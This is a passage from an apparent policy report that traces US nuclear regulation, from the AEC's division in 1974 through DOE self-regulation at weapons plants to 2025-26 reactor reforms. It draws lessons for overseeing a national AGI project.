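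Public hearings on the criteria ran from January 1972 to July 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, represented local opponents of nuclear plants and questioned the AEC's witnesses at length. Engineers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Idaho site, both funded by the AEC, testified that the evidence did not justify the agency's confidence. Internal documents showed that some regulatory staff had doubts too. At the end of 1973 the AEC adopted stricter criteria, which lowered the maximum temperature from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

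Regulators at the AEC did not control the research they relied on. According to the Senate Committee, an office on the development side managed reactor safety research, and contractors carried out most of it in AEC-owned laboratories. An engineer who found a problem therefore reported it through an organisation that wanted the reactors built. Experts did speak up, most effectively at public hearings, where they were questioned by outsiders who had access to some of the documents. A secret AGI project would have similar experts but would probably not hold such hearings.

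### How the 1974 Act got through Congress

The conflict of interest was not the only reason Congress divided the AEC, and it may not have been the main one. In 1971, President Nixon first proposed a large Department of Natural Resources that would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research. The AEC would otherwise have continued as before and kept its regulators. Nixon proposed a separate nuclear regulator only in June 1973, along with an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) based on the AEC's laboratories. By then the AEC itself wanted the separation.

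The Arab oil embargo began that October. In a televised address on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to deal with the energy agency before his other reorganisation plans, because he wanted the country to become self-sufficient in energy. Holifield, who had quarrelled with Strauss 17 years earlier, sponsored the House bill, which passed in December. The Senate Government Operations Committee approved its own version the following May by ten votes to none.

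Most official explanations of the division also gave a bigger research agency as the first purpose. The Senate Committee described the separation of regulation as an "additional purpose" and a response to growing criticism. The budget office's memo to President Ford, in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) file, listed the separation second and called it "a reform long sought by many groups".

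Nixon's bill did little for the regulators beyond separating them. The Senate Committee complained that the bill would have "simply renamed" the AEC and kept its regulatory division, under commissioners who did not need new Senate confirmation. Environmental groups told the committee they feared ERDA would favour nuclear energy over other sources and the new regulator would be too weak. The senators responded by requiring new confirmations and giving the regulator its own research staff, which they considered essential to complete the separation.

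Critics had complained about the AEC for almost twenty years, so oil seems to explain why the bill moved when it did. Oil does not explain why Congress kept the regulators out of ERDA or why senators worked so hard to strengthen them. Complaints about the AEC's conflict of interest probably explain both. *Atomic Fission* (2025), the official history by the NRC and Energy Department historians, Wellock and Boyle, is the first detailed account of how the Act passed. In the DOE (2025) announcement of the book, Eric Boyle said one of its main aims was to explain how the agencies got through "a series of related crises".

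The combination of motives made the reform easier. The development side lost its regulators but in return got a larger organisation and a leading part in a five-year, $10 billion energy research programme. A government trying to take safety work away from a national AGI project without compensating the project might meet much more resistance.

### Who got the staff and the money

President Ford signed the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974) on 11 October 1974, and the two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975. In section 2(c), Congress found it "in the public interest" to separate the AEC's licensing and related regulatory functions from its other functions, and promised adequate technical resources for each.

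In its first budget year ERDA was to have 7,124 employees and $4,193 million, according to the White House file. The NRC was to have about 1,900 employees and $140 million, roughly a thirtieth of the money. Another 85,000 or so people worked for ERDA's contractors in government-owned laboratories and plants. The NRC did not need to be as big as ERDA to regulate power stations, and it was better off than the old regulatory division. But ERDA and its contractors had most of the technical knowledge, so the Act required ERDA to provide the NRC with research services and physical access to ERDA's facilities.

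The NRC's first head also came from the AEC. The American Institute of Physics reported in its magazine that the job would go to William Anders, an astronaut who had been an AEC commissioner. This continuity made sense for an agency that had to license complicated machines from its first day, but it also meant that the NRC was less separate from the AEC in practice than on paper.

### What the NRC could not regulate

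The Act did not give the NRC general authority over the government's own nuclear sites. Section 202 lists the ERDA facilities that needed an NRC licence, and there are only four kinds:

- demonstration fast breeder reactors, when they supplied power to a utility or tested whether the design was commercially suitable
- other new demonstration reactors used in either of those ways
- stores for high-level radioactive waste from licensed activities, such as power stations
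- facilities built for the long-term storage of ERDA's own high-level waste, unless they were part of research and development.

The Senate Committee included demonstration reactors because they would lead to commercial use, and giving regulators early access would teach them about the technology and speed up later licensing. The Committee was not trying to create an outside judge for the state's nuclear programme.

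Section 2(b) kept weapons production with the developers by putting the AEC's "military and production activities" in ERDA, and the committee expected ERDA to carry them out "in much the same manner" as before. They accounted for $1,542 million of ERDA's first budget, more than the AEC's entire civilian energy programme. In three other places the U.S. Congress wrote that nothing in the NRC's new powers limited ERDA's responsibility for the safety or security of its own operations. The Energy Department (DOE) inherited this arrangement when it absorbed ERDA in 1977. DOE is still largely a nuclear weapons department, at least by cost. Boyle told DOE that the legacy of weapons development had taken more than two-thirds of its budget in recent years.

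The NRC (2014) claimed in a blog post that by separating the regulator from the promoter, the United States had "led the way in ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". That is fair if "industry" means private power companies, because the 1974 Act separated the regulation of private plants from the state's development work. A government could follow this example exactly by creating a strict, independent regulator for AI companies, and still leave its own AGI project to regulate itself.

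The Act also did not concern a treaty. The NRC was not designed to tell the Soviet Union whether the United States was keeping a promise, and most dealings with other countries went to the development agency, ERDA. In a letter in the White House file, the State Department advised Ford that the bill gave ERDA responsibility for international cooperation on both military and civil atomic energy, with the possible exception of licensing nuclear exports.

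### How independent the NRC has remained

The NRC has five members, who serve five-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. Under section 201(e) the president may remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The president also chooses the chairman and can replace that person as chairman at will. The AEC's commissioners had the same protection against removal by the president, but they still favoured development, which was one of their agency's goals.

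Critics soon complained that the old attitudes had survived. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, in which part of a Pennsylvania reactor's core melted, a presidential commission concluded that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. A clearer example came in 2001, when NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to reduce the cost to the owner. The NRC had no legal duty to promote nuclear power, so dividing the AEC had not removed every reason for leniency.

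Others have criticised the NRC for being slow and expensive. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a 2026 report by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues for the Energy Innovation Reform Project (EIRP), traces five decades of attempts to reform it. The report describes how the agency's size followed hopes for the industry. When companies seemed ready to order many new reactors in the early 2000s, Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds. Most of the orders never came, and the agency shrank again. The NRC could set its own safety rules, but it still depended on Congress for money.

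In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear energy. This resembles the AEC's old aim, which the NRC's *History* describes as protecting the public without "excessive requirements" that would hold back the industry. But a duty to avoid needless delay is weaker than a duty to promote the industry, and a regulator also does harm if it takes years to review a safe design.

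President Trump went further in February 2025, when he signed the executive order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. It made independent regulators send their important rules to the White House for review, and it made the legal views of the president and the attorney general binding on the regulators' staff. For a treaty, this power over legal interpretation could matter more than control over budgets. If the president decided that two training runs did not count as one, a regulator under such an order would have to accept that.

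Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, dealt only with the NRC. It set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and called for a quick approval route for designs that the Energy Department or the Pentagon had already tested. For those designs, the NRC was not to re-examine risks that the other department had addressed. Congress had created the NRC so that someone other than the developers would judge a reactor, and this instruction returned part of that judgement to the developers. When federal funding ran out that autumn, a notice on the NRC's web page for Wellock and Boyle's history listed critical health and safety functions and the tasks in the president's order as the work that would continue.

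In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. Hanson said the president had given no cause, contrary to the law. The Supreme Court had already let Trump keep members of two other independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Court heard in December 2025, the government asked it to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that allowed Congress to protect such officials from dismissal without cause. The interim orders had already weakened that protection in practice, whatever the final judgment, because an official could lose most of a term waiting for the courts.

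The NRC has kept its legal form for half a century and still licenses private reactors. Its independence from the developers has lasted better than its independence from the president. For a national AGI project, independence from the president would be more useful, because the president would be in charge of the project.

### Objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology

Some researchers distrust any comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a weapon. AI has thousands of ordinary uses, and private companies developed much of it for commercial reasons, while nuclear technology began as a secret government monopoly. Plutonium is also hard to make and can be weighed, whereas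 anyone who steals a finished AI model can copy it almost for free.

These are good reasons not to copy nuclear rules for handling materials or licensing reactors. They are weaker objections to the comparison here, which is between institutions. The AEC's commissioners approved the Michigan breeder early because they wanted their programme to show results, and they would have faced the same temptation with any other kind of machine. The public hospitals and power plants in Konisky and Teodoro's study, most of which were not nuclear, broke environmental rules more often than private ones.

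But the technology affects how well an institution can work. The emergency cooling hearings lasted 18 months, which was tolerable for reactors that took years to build and ran for decades. An AI developer might train and replace a model in that time. Engineers could also test cooling systems with pipes and heaters, even if they disagreed about the results. There is much less agreement on how to test whether an advanced AI system is safe. An AI regulator with the NRC's powers might therefore be less effective than the NRC.

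The NRC has mainly dealt with companies that need a licence to sell electricity, but a national AGI project would have more in common with the bomb factories and weapons laboratories that Congress left under ERDA.

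## Nuclear weapons plants that went on regulating themselves

ERDA, and later DOE, decided how safe the weapons plants had to be and whether they met the standard. According to *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998), by Congress's audit office, GAO, DOE was the only federal agency whose sites were essentially exempt from regulation by both the NRC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects most American workers. DOE had 3,500 nuclear facilities at 34 sites.

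### How DOE regulated its contractors

The government owned the weapons plants, but companies such as General Electric, Dow Chemical and Rockwell ran them. DOE regulated these companies mainly through their contracts.

The Department of Energy (DOE) wrote the safety rules for its own weapons plants. Most were "orders", internal directives that officials could change without consulting the public. An order bound the company running a plant only once DOE had put it in the company's contract. A company that ignored an order had usually broken a contract rather than a law, and people living near the plant could not enforce that contract.

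DOE's field offices then inspected the weapons plants and also had to make sure the plants delivered parts on schedule, so an inspector who found a serious problem reported it to a manager who needed production to continue.

DOE also decided how much the companies earned. It reimbursed their costs and paid them a fee, part of which, the award fee, depended on DOE's own assessment of their work. Production usually counted most in that assessment. In 1989 the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, ordered that at least 51 per cent of the award fee depend on safety, health and the environment. If neighbours sued a company over a nuclear release, the government normally paid the company's costs.

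Finally, DOE controlled what the public could learn. Much information about weapons production was secret by law, and the officials who classified it worked for the department it might embarrass. GAO cites a 1995 advisory committee, set up by DOE, which found that secrecy had been a shield against public scrutiny.

### Uranium from Fernald

The Fernald plant, about 18 miles from Cincinnati, made uranium metal for the weapons programme from the early 1950s until 1989. Its filters often failed, and uranium dust escaped through the stacks. A later study for the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the plant had released about 310 tonnes of uranium into the air and nearly 100 tonnes into rivers and streams. Another study for the same agency estimated that the plant would cause about 85 extra lung cancer deaths (range 25 to about 300) among people living nearby. Most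 of that risk came from radon, a radioactive gas that leaked from waste silos.

The AEC and the plant's operator, National Lead of Ohio, had known about uranium losses since the 1950s. In 1981 DOE learned that uranium had reached private wells near the plant, but the families who used them did not find out for about three years. The wider public took notice in late 1984, after DOE disclosed that nearly 300 pounds of uranium dust had escaped from one building. Residents sued the company in January 1985, and the state of Ohio sued DOE the following year.

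In October 1988, a House hearing and papers from the residents' case showed that officials had known about the releases for decades and had put off paying for repairs. By then the plant had been running for more than 35 years. DOE settled the residents' case in 1989 for $78 million, part of which paid for medical monitoring. Taxpayers covered the settlement, although the company had made the releases.

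### Two fires and a raid at Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, about 16 miles from Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. On 11 September 1957, plutonium caught fire in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous material. The fire burned through the building's filters, and some plutonium escaped. The AEC acknowledged the fire but assured the public that no significant contamination had spread. A larger fire on 11 May 1969 nearly breached the roof of another building.

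After the second fire, Edward Martell, a chemist at a civilian laboratory in nearby Boulder, tested the soil around the plant and found plutonium. The AEC confirmed his result in 1970 but traced most of it to drums of contaminated oil that had leaked in an open field for years. The AEC was probably right about the source, and Colorado's later studies found a low added cancer risk to the public. But the AEC had known about the leaking drums for years, and people living downwind learned of the contamination only because an outsider tested the soil.

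Rockwell took over the plant in 1975. In the 1980s it began to mix toxic sludge from the plant's ponds with cement, which was supposed to set into solid blocks. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Rockwell International v. United States* (2007), Rockwell knew by October 1986 that some of the blocks had not set, but DOE found out only in May 1988, when several began to leak. DOE then reduced Rockwell's award fee. Relying on fees to enforce safety can give a company a reason to keep quiet, since Rockwell lost money only after DOE learned of the problem.

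James Stone, an engineer whom Rockwell had laid off, went to the FBI in 1987 with 2,300 pages of documents. On 6 June 1989, about 75 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided the bomb plant, which belonged to another part of the federal government, to search for evidence of crime. They had arranged to get in by asking for a meeting about a terrorist threat.

Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental offences and paid $18.5 million, less than it had received in bonuses for running the plant. The grand jury had also wanted to charge individuals, including DOE officials. Prosecutors refused, partly on the grounds that DOE's culture had encouraged the offences. Neighbours who sued Rockwell and Dow in 1990 reached a $375 million settlement only in 2016.

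### Iodine and waste at Hanford

Hanford, in Washington State, began producing plutonium in 1944. Workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which released iodine-131. This radioactive iodine settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. Hanford released about 700,000 curies of it, mostly by the end of 1947, compared with fewer than 20 curies from the accident at Three Mile Island.

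Some of the iodine came from a deliberate test in December 1949 called the Green Run. Hanford processed fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days and released some 8,000 curies, apparently to help the Air Force learn to detect Soviet plutonium plants. Hanford's scientists measured the iodine on vegetation, but nobody warned the people who lived nearby.

Local people learned about the releases in February 1986, after about 40 years of secrecy, when DOE published 19,000 pages of old documents under pressure from citizens' groups and journalists in Spokane. The releases were large, but their health effects are less certain. A federal study of some 3,400 people, completed in 2002, found no sign that those with higher estimated doses had more thyroid disease.

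Hanford's waste has been a longer-lasting problem. The site stored about 56 million gallons in 177 underground tanks, and more than a third of the tanks are known or suspected to have leaked. In 1973 one tank lost 115,000 gallons over about seven weeks. Self-regulation failed here even without a cover-up. Instruments had recorded the falling level, but nobody had studied the readings properly.

Workers who found safety problems also had trouble getting attention. Casey Ruud, a safety auditor at Hanford, found serious faults in how the site handled plutonium, but his audits had little effect until *The Seattle Times* reported on them in 1986. Plutonium processing stopped soon afterwards.

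The government has paid nearly $2.7 billion to thousands of Hanford workers for illnesses linked to radiation and toxic chemicals, according to a news report reproduced in Three Mile Island Alert's *DOE memo on ALARA*. DOE estimates that finishing the clean-up will cost $364 billion to $590 billion.

### Courts and Congress intervene, 1984 to 1992

Outside regulation began with a case about another weapons plant, Y-12 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 1983, after a local newspaper asked for the records, DOE disclosed that the plant had lost about two million pounds of mercury. Two environmental groups sued under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the federal hazardous waste law. DOE argued that the law did not apply, because it would interfere with the department's powers over atomic energy.

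In April 1984, in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation v. Hodel*, a federal judge ruled that the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act applied to nuclear weapons plants. He saw no need for a general exemption because the Act already protected secret information and let the president exempt a site in the paramount interest of the country. The ruling gave the EPA and the states a legal basis for regulating the plants. It also made the Rocky Flats raid possible, since the agents were looking for breaches of the same kind of law.

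The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988 let DOE fine its contractors up to $100,000 a day for each breach of its nuclear safety rules, while renewing the government's promise to cover their liability for nuclear accidents. DOE took about five years to issue the first rules it could enforce with these fines, and it could still enforce its ordinary orders only through its contracts. The Act also exempted several non-profit operators from paying the fines, including the University of California, which ran the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. For the other contractors, DOE decided whether to impose fines, even though it also wanted the plants' output.

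States were more independent but had less power. In Ohio's case over Fernald, the Supreme Court ruled in April 1992 that a state could not fine the federal government for past violations of the hazardous waste and clean water laws. That October, Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which allowed fines for hazardous waste violations but left the ruling on water pollution in place.

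The 1992 Act also let the EPA issue orders to other federal agencies. The Justice Department had resisted this because both sides answered to the same president. Congress compromised by letting an agency discuss an EPA order with the head of the EPA before the order became final. State officials did not work for the president, so the White House could not restrain them as easily.

GAO found that by 1998 the EPA and the states regulated most releases, waste management and clean-up at DOE sites. They could not regulate some purely radioactive waste, or use the Clean Water Act to regulate radioactive releases to water. DOE also kept control of nuclear safety and most worker safety, though a board that Congress created in 1988 advised it on its defence sites. Outside regulators could therefore fine DOE for a leaking waste drum, but in most cases they could not stop a dangerous process inside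 a building.

### Secrecy, urgency and expertise

O'Leary (1995), testifying to the Senate as Energy Secretary in *FY 1996 Budget for Nation Security Program*, attributed self-regulation to the urgency of making nuclear weapons and the need for secrecy. Defenders of self-regulation could add that the people who made plutonium understood its dangers best.

Secrecy was needed at first. Iodine releases can reveal how much fuel a plant is processing, which is why the Air Force wanted to measure them. But a Soviet weapons designer would have learned little from knowing that a family's well in Ohio contained uranium. After 1984, state and EPA inspectors entered the weapons plants and enforced the law while protecting secrets.

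Urgency can explain some of the early releases, but not the decades of self-regulation that followed. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so Hanford could cut its releases sharply by letting fuel cool longer. It did so after the war while still making plutonium. O'Leary told the senators that with the Cold War over, a separate system of self-regulation seemed unnecessary to many people, including some in her department.

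DOE and its contractors did have rare expertise, but much of the record concerns experts whose findings did not reach anyone willing to act on them, as with Ruud's audits and the readings from the leaking tank. O'Leary herself opposed moving the weapons laboratories to the Pentagon, arguing that their independence from the military kept safety from coming second to a weapon's performance. The same reasoning would favour a safety regulator independent of DOE.

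It would be unfair to blame all the damage on self-regulation, because private factories also polluted heavily in the 1940s and 1950s. The difference between DOE and private industry is clearer from 1980, when federal hazardous waste rules began to apply to private companies. DOE claimed to be exempt until it lost in court. The 1995 advisory committee concluded from the contamination and the cleanup cost that "self-regulation has failed".

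The people who exposed the problems could sue, vote, talk to reporters or call the FBI, and it still often took them years or decades. A rival state would have few of these options.

### New reactors under DOE's authority

DOE never lost the power to approve its own reactors. For years this mattered little to the nuclear industry, because the department had only a few, mostly for research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Secretary to use this power in a pilot programme for reactors outside the national laboratories (Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy*, 2025). The secretary was to approve at least three reactors, with the goal of getting each to criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026.

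The order relied on a law that covers reactors built "under contract with and for the account of" the Department of Energy (DOE). But the companies would pay to build, test and dismantle the reactors, according to Nuclear News' *DOE opens pilot program to authorize test reactors outside national labs* (2025). DOE offered the companies easier access to investors and a fast route to an NRC licence. DOE could therefore approve a reactor as one of its own even if a company had designed it, financed it and hoped to sell it.

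Lyman (2026) calls this framework "legally dubious" in *Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives by Department of Energy*, a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists. A government could try something similar with AI. If the law exempted state projects from the rules for private developers, a government contract might be enough to exempt a company's training run.

The Department of Energy (DOE) set out the approval process in its *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025). A company first signs a contract and agrees with DOE which safety requirements will apply. It then submits a preliminary safety analysis when the design is about half finished, and a final one when the reactor is substantially complete. DOE checks that the plant and staff are ready before allowing the reactor to start.

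The Office of Nuclear Energy, whose mission is to advance nuclear power, approves the safety analysis. The Energy Secretary approves the start-up of each new reactor, and the president had told the Secretary to get three reactors running by a fixed date. This is close to the position of the AEC's commissioners in 1956, except that a president has now set the deadline in writing.

Companies can propose alternatives to DOE's requirements or ask for exemptions. The approving official is supposed to decide on an exemption within 14 days and is the "final arbiter" of what the regulations mean. Reviewers normally have 45 days to approve a safety document or send back significant comments, which they must limit to the safety of workers and the public.

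There are some safeguards. The reviewers must be independent of the company's design work, and DOE can bring in outside experts. Companies must also keep DOE's procedures for handling employees' concerns and technical staff's disagreements with safety decisions, and can't substitute their own. These could help someone like Ruud, although the complaint would still go to DOE.

### What DOE changed in its safety orders

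DOE rewrote its orders for the programme during the second half of 2025 and shared them with the companies but not the public. NPR obtained more than a dozen of the new orders and reported the changes that January in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). By its count, DOE had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the original text. The new orders loosened groundwater protections, required less record-keeping and raised the radiation dose at which a worker's exposure triggers an official accident investigation.

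The number of pages is a crude measure, since a shorter rule can be just as strict. DOE's own list of changes is more useful. An official from its Idaho office presented it to companies in May 2026, in slides that appear in the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Launch Pad Industry Day Presentations* (2026):

| Subject | What DOE changed |
|---|---|
| Critical safety systems | Removed the chapter on assigning an engineer to each system |
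| Staff | Removed education and experience requirements |
| Start-up | One readiness review, lasting three weeks |
| Oversight | More reliance on the contractor's own checks; only high-level events reportable to the local DOE office |
| Security | Replaced ten orders with one |
| Radiation | Removed the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable |

The change to oversight is the most worrying given what happened at Rocky Flats, where Rockwell knew about the defective waste blocks long before DOE did. If a contractor now has to report only serious events, DOE may miss the small failures that come before them.

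DOE told NPR that removing unnecessary regulation would help innovation "without jeopardizing safety". It said it had shared early copies of the orders with companies to develop a faster process and expected to publish them later in the year. The copies NPR saw were marked "Approved" on the cover. Seth Cohen, a DOE lawyer working on the president's orders, had earlier told industry leaders that the department's job was to make sure the government was "no longer a barrier".

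Lyman said that DOE had replaced detailed requirements with vague ones that left much to the companies' discretion and would be hard to enforce. Christopher Hanson, the NRC commissioner whom Trump had dismissed, told NPR that relaxing the standards in secret would not build public trust.

The orders appeared on an Idaho National Laboratory website by late February. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that the laboratory announced this in reply to NPR's freedom of information request. The public waited months for the orders, rather than decades as at Hanford, but companies were already building reactors under them by then.

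DOE cannot change everything this way, because its formal regulations normally require public notice and comment. It followed that procedure for worker safety in *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026). Its reasons included flexibility, lower costs and better worker engagement, according to Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026). DOE also created an exclusion that could spare advanced reactors a full environmental review. Common Dreams' *Making America Unsafe Again* reports that DOE said earlier reviews of similar technology would inform its analysis of each reactor. Lyman answered that these designs had existed mostly on paper and therefore needed more scrutiny.

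### A dispute over radiation doses

The best-known change was to a principle called ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable". The law limits the radiation dose a person may receive, and ALARA requires operators to keep doses further below those limits when they reasonably can. *DOE kills radiation safety standard* (Camacho, 2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had ended DOE's use of ALARA in January. NPR found that officials had begun removing it from the new orders the previous August, before he approved the change.

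There is a reasonable case for reform. Kathryn Huff, who ran the Office of Nuclear Energy until 2024, told NPR that some operators had applied ALARA too strictly and that it was worth reconsidering. Without ALARA, companies could use less concrete shielding and let staff work longer shifts, which would save money but might increase workers' radiation doses.

It has been hard to tell what the rule now is. DOE told NPR in January that its ALARA standards "have not changed", even though they were gone from the orders. Campbell, Jochim and Noble (2026), in *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*, noted that the memo left the legal dose limits alone. In May, one DOE slide described its radiation regulation as already revised, with new dose limits, while another called higher limits for the public a proposal. In July, McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators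 seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported that DOE had stopped using ALARA. A foreign inspector would struggle to verify compliance with a rule whose current text was this unclear.

The NRC also wants to drop ALARA in response to a presidential order, but it published its proposal and took public comments until the end of August. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes both supporters and critics who had been able to read it. The NRC kept its scientific model of radiation risk, which the president's order had criticized. The agency's independence has not protected ALARA, but the public comment process let outsiders object before the rule changed.

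### From DOE approval to an NRC licence

DOE met the president's deadline. Four reactors reached criticality between 4 June and 4 July 2026, three in the pilot programme and one in a related scheme, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). One was at a state energy laboratory in Utah, outside the national laboratories. At least two of the tests were at "zero power", which produces almost no heat and little radioactive waste. The tests showed that DOE could approve reactors quickly, but they provided little evidence of whether its new rules would prevent an accident at full power.

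DOE's slides suggest that its reviewers examined submissions critically. They complained of unrealistic timetables and "significantly deficient" safety documents. They also warned companies that AI was no substitute for experts who checked the work, and that requests to shorten the 45-day reviews would rarely succeed. Careful reviewers can make self-regulation safer, but their superiors still decide whether a reactor starts.

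A company that wants to sell electricity still needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, a final NRC rule from autumn 2026, lets the company use DOE's earlier approval as part of its case. This avoids repeating sound technical work and gives the NRC data from a real reactor. Lyman warns that the NRC has agreed to greatly restrict its own reviews of such designs. If it restricts them, a DOE mistake could carry over into the commercial industry.

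The NRC's guidance for these applications took effect on 23 November. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that the commission also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that month. The committee had raised doubts about the Michigan breeder in 1956.

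## An outside board for the weapons plants, and the regulator they never got

Congress set up one permanent outside check on nuclear safety in the weapons plants, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), in 1988, after the contamination at Fernald and elsewhere came to light. The DNFSB can inspect DOE's plants and publish advice that the Energy Secretary must answer, but it can't stop work. During the 1990s DOE promised to accept a full regulator, tried the idea at three sites, and then dropped it.

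### What the DNFSB can do

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) explained in a report to Congress why its role is advisory. The Senate Armed Services Committee, under Sam Nunn, wanted a board that would advise on safety while the Energy Secretary kept the final say. Congress largely adopted that plan for reasons of national security. The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them.

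The DNFSB can find out almost as much as a regulator could. It can enter the plants, subpoena documents, hold public hearings and require reports from DOE. It must also review DOE's safety orders, and the designs of new plants before construction starts. Its remit excludes naval reactors and the transport of nuclear weapons.

The DNFSB has much less power to change what it finds. It can send the Energy Secretary a recommendation, which the Secretary may accept or reject in whole or in part. By law, the Secretary has 45 days to answer and, if the answer is yes, another 90 to produce a plan. When the danger is severe or imminent, the recommendation also goes to the president and the Defense Secretary. If DOE can't afford the work, the Energy Secretary must tell the president and Congress. But the DNFSB can't license a plant, write a binding rule, fine a contractor or shut anything down.

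This timetable would be too slow for AI, because an illegal training run on the million-chip network imagined earlier could finish before the Secretary's reply was due.

By late 1998 the DNFSB had issued 38 sets of recommendations, containing 174 items, on less than $15 million a year, and no Energy Secretary had rejected one. That record is weaker evidence of the board's influence than it looks, because a Secretary can easily accept a recommendation and then take years to carry it out.

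### Ten years to deal with unstable plutonium

Recommendation 94-1, of May 1994, is a good example. When the Cold War ended, DOE stopped making weapons material so abruptly that much of it stayed wherever it was in the process. The Savannah River site in South Carolina had tens of thousands of gallons of plutonium solution in tanks. At Hanford, used reactor fuel was corroding in an old pool near the Columbia River. Other sites had stored plutonium in contact with plastic, which can break down and release gas. The DNFSB warned that serious hazards could develop within two or three years and wanted DOE to deal with the most dangerous material in that time.

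The Energy Secretary accepted the recommendation that summer. Under the law, DOE must carry out its plan within a year or explain to Congress why it can't. DOE's plan, dated February 1995, set a deadline of May 2002. Savannah River converted its most worrying plutonium solutions fairly quickly, but other work fell behind, and GAO reported on the delays in 1998. According to a summary by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, GAO also found that DOE was keeping about 10,000 plutonium cores in containers that both DOE and the DNFSB considered unsuitable for extended storage. In January 2000 the DNFSB issued a second recommendation to press DOE to finish. Hanford removed the last of the fuel from its pools in October 2004.

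The DNFSB got DOE to commit to a public schedule, so Congress and the plants' neighbours could see when DOE missed it, but the board couldn't make DOE keep to it. A regulator with the power to stop work might not have done much better, because the plants had already stopped and the danger came from what they had left behind. That power is more useful against something people are still doing, such as a training run.

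Some other recommendations changed how DOE managed safety in general. One led DOE to compare its safety standards with the NRC's, and another to set up its first department-wide programme for checking that staff in critical safety jobs were technically competent. A third led to "authorization agreements", in which DOE and a contractor set the safety conditions for hazardous work. By November 1998, 40 of these agreements covered 77 facilities and activities. They resembled licences, except that DOE both wanted the work done and decided whether the conditions were good enough.

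Most of this record comes from a report in which the DNFSB argued that it should be kept. But GAO, which had criticised DOE's self-regulation for years, also credited the DNFSB with "significant contributions" to safety at the defence plants.

### The plan to hand DOE's sites to the NRC

Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary made the first commitment to outside regulation in 1993, but only for worker safety, which she wanted OSHA to take over. The following year, four members of the House proposed that the NRC license all new DOE nuclear facilities. John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, told a hearing that the NRC should regulate the defence sites. The DNFSB's chairman, John Conway, opposed this, and DOE asked for time to consider it. The bill never reached a vote.

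O'Leary then asked Ahearne and Gerard Scannell, a former head of OSHA, to lead an advisory committee. In December 1995 the committee concluded that self-regulation had failed. It recommended that one outside agency regulate safety at all of DOE's nuclear facilities, and suggested either the NRC or a DNFSB with new powers. OSHA would protect most workers. The committee would have left the safety of nuclear explosives themselves to DOE. A DNFSB member on the committee dissented.

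A working group of federal officials, mostly from DOE, turned this into two options in 1996. The NRC and the DNFSB could share the work permanently, which would cost the two agencies $50 million to $60 million a year. Or the NRC could take over everything in stages, at $150 million to $200 million a year. The second plan would have started with research sites and ended, after about ten years, with the weapons plants. The DNFSB would then have closed and its remaining staff would have joined the NRC. O'Leary chose the second plan in December 1996 and said DOE would propose the necessary law.

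DOE never sent Congress a bill. O'Leary left office the next month. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) was willing to take the job if it got enough money and staff and a clear statement of its powers. But in June 1997 the new Energy Secretary, Federico Peña, agreed with the NRC's chairman to run a trial instead. DOE called this a more "business-like" way to proceed. GAO saw it as a retreat, because the question was now whether to bring in outside regulation rather than how.

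### What the trial found

In the trial, NRC staff inspected DOE facilities as if the NRC already regulated them, and worked out what it would take to license them. The agreement of November 1997 provided for six to ten sites over two years. They completed three:

- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California
- a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge, Tennessee
- a storage pool for used reactor fuel at Savannah River

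The next site was to be a laboratory at Hanford. In December 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) reported that wording in a congressional budget document had significantly changed the schedule for current and planned sites.

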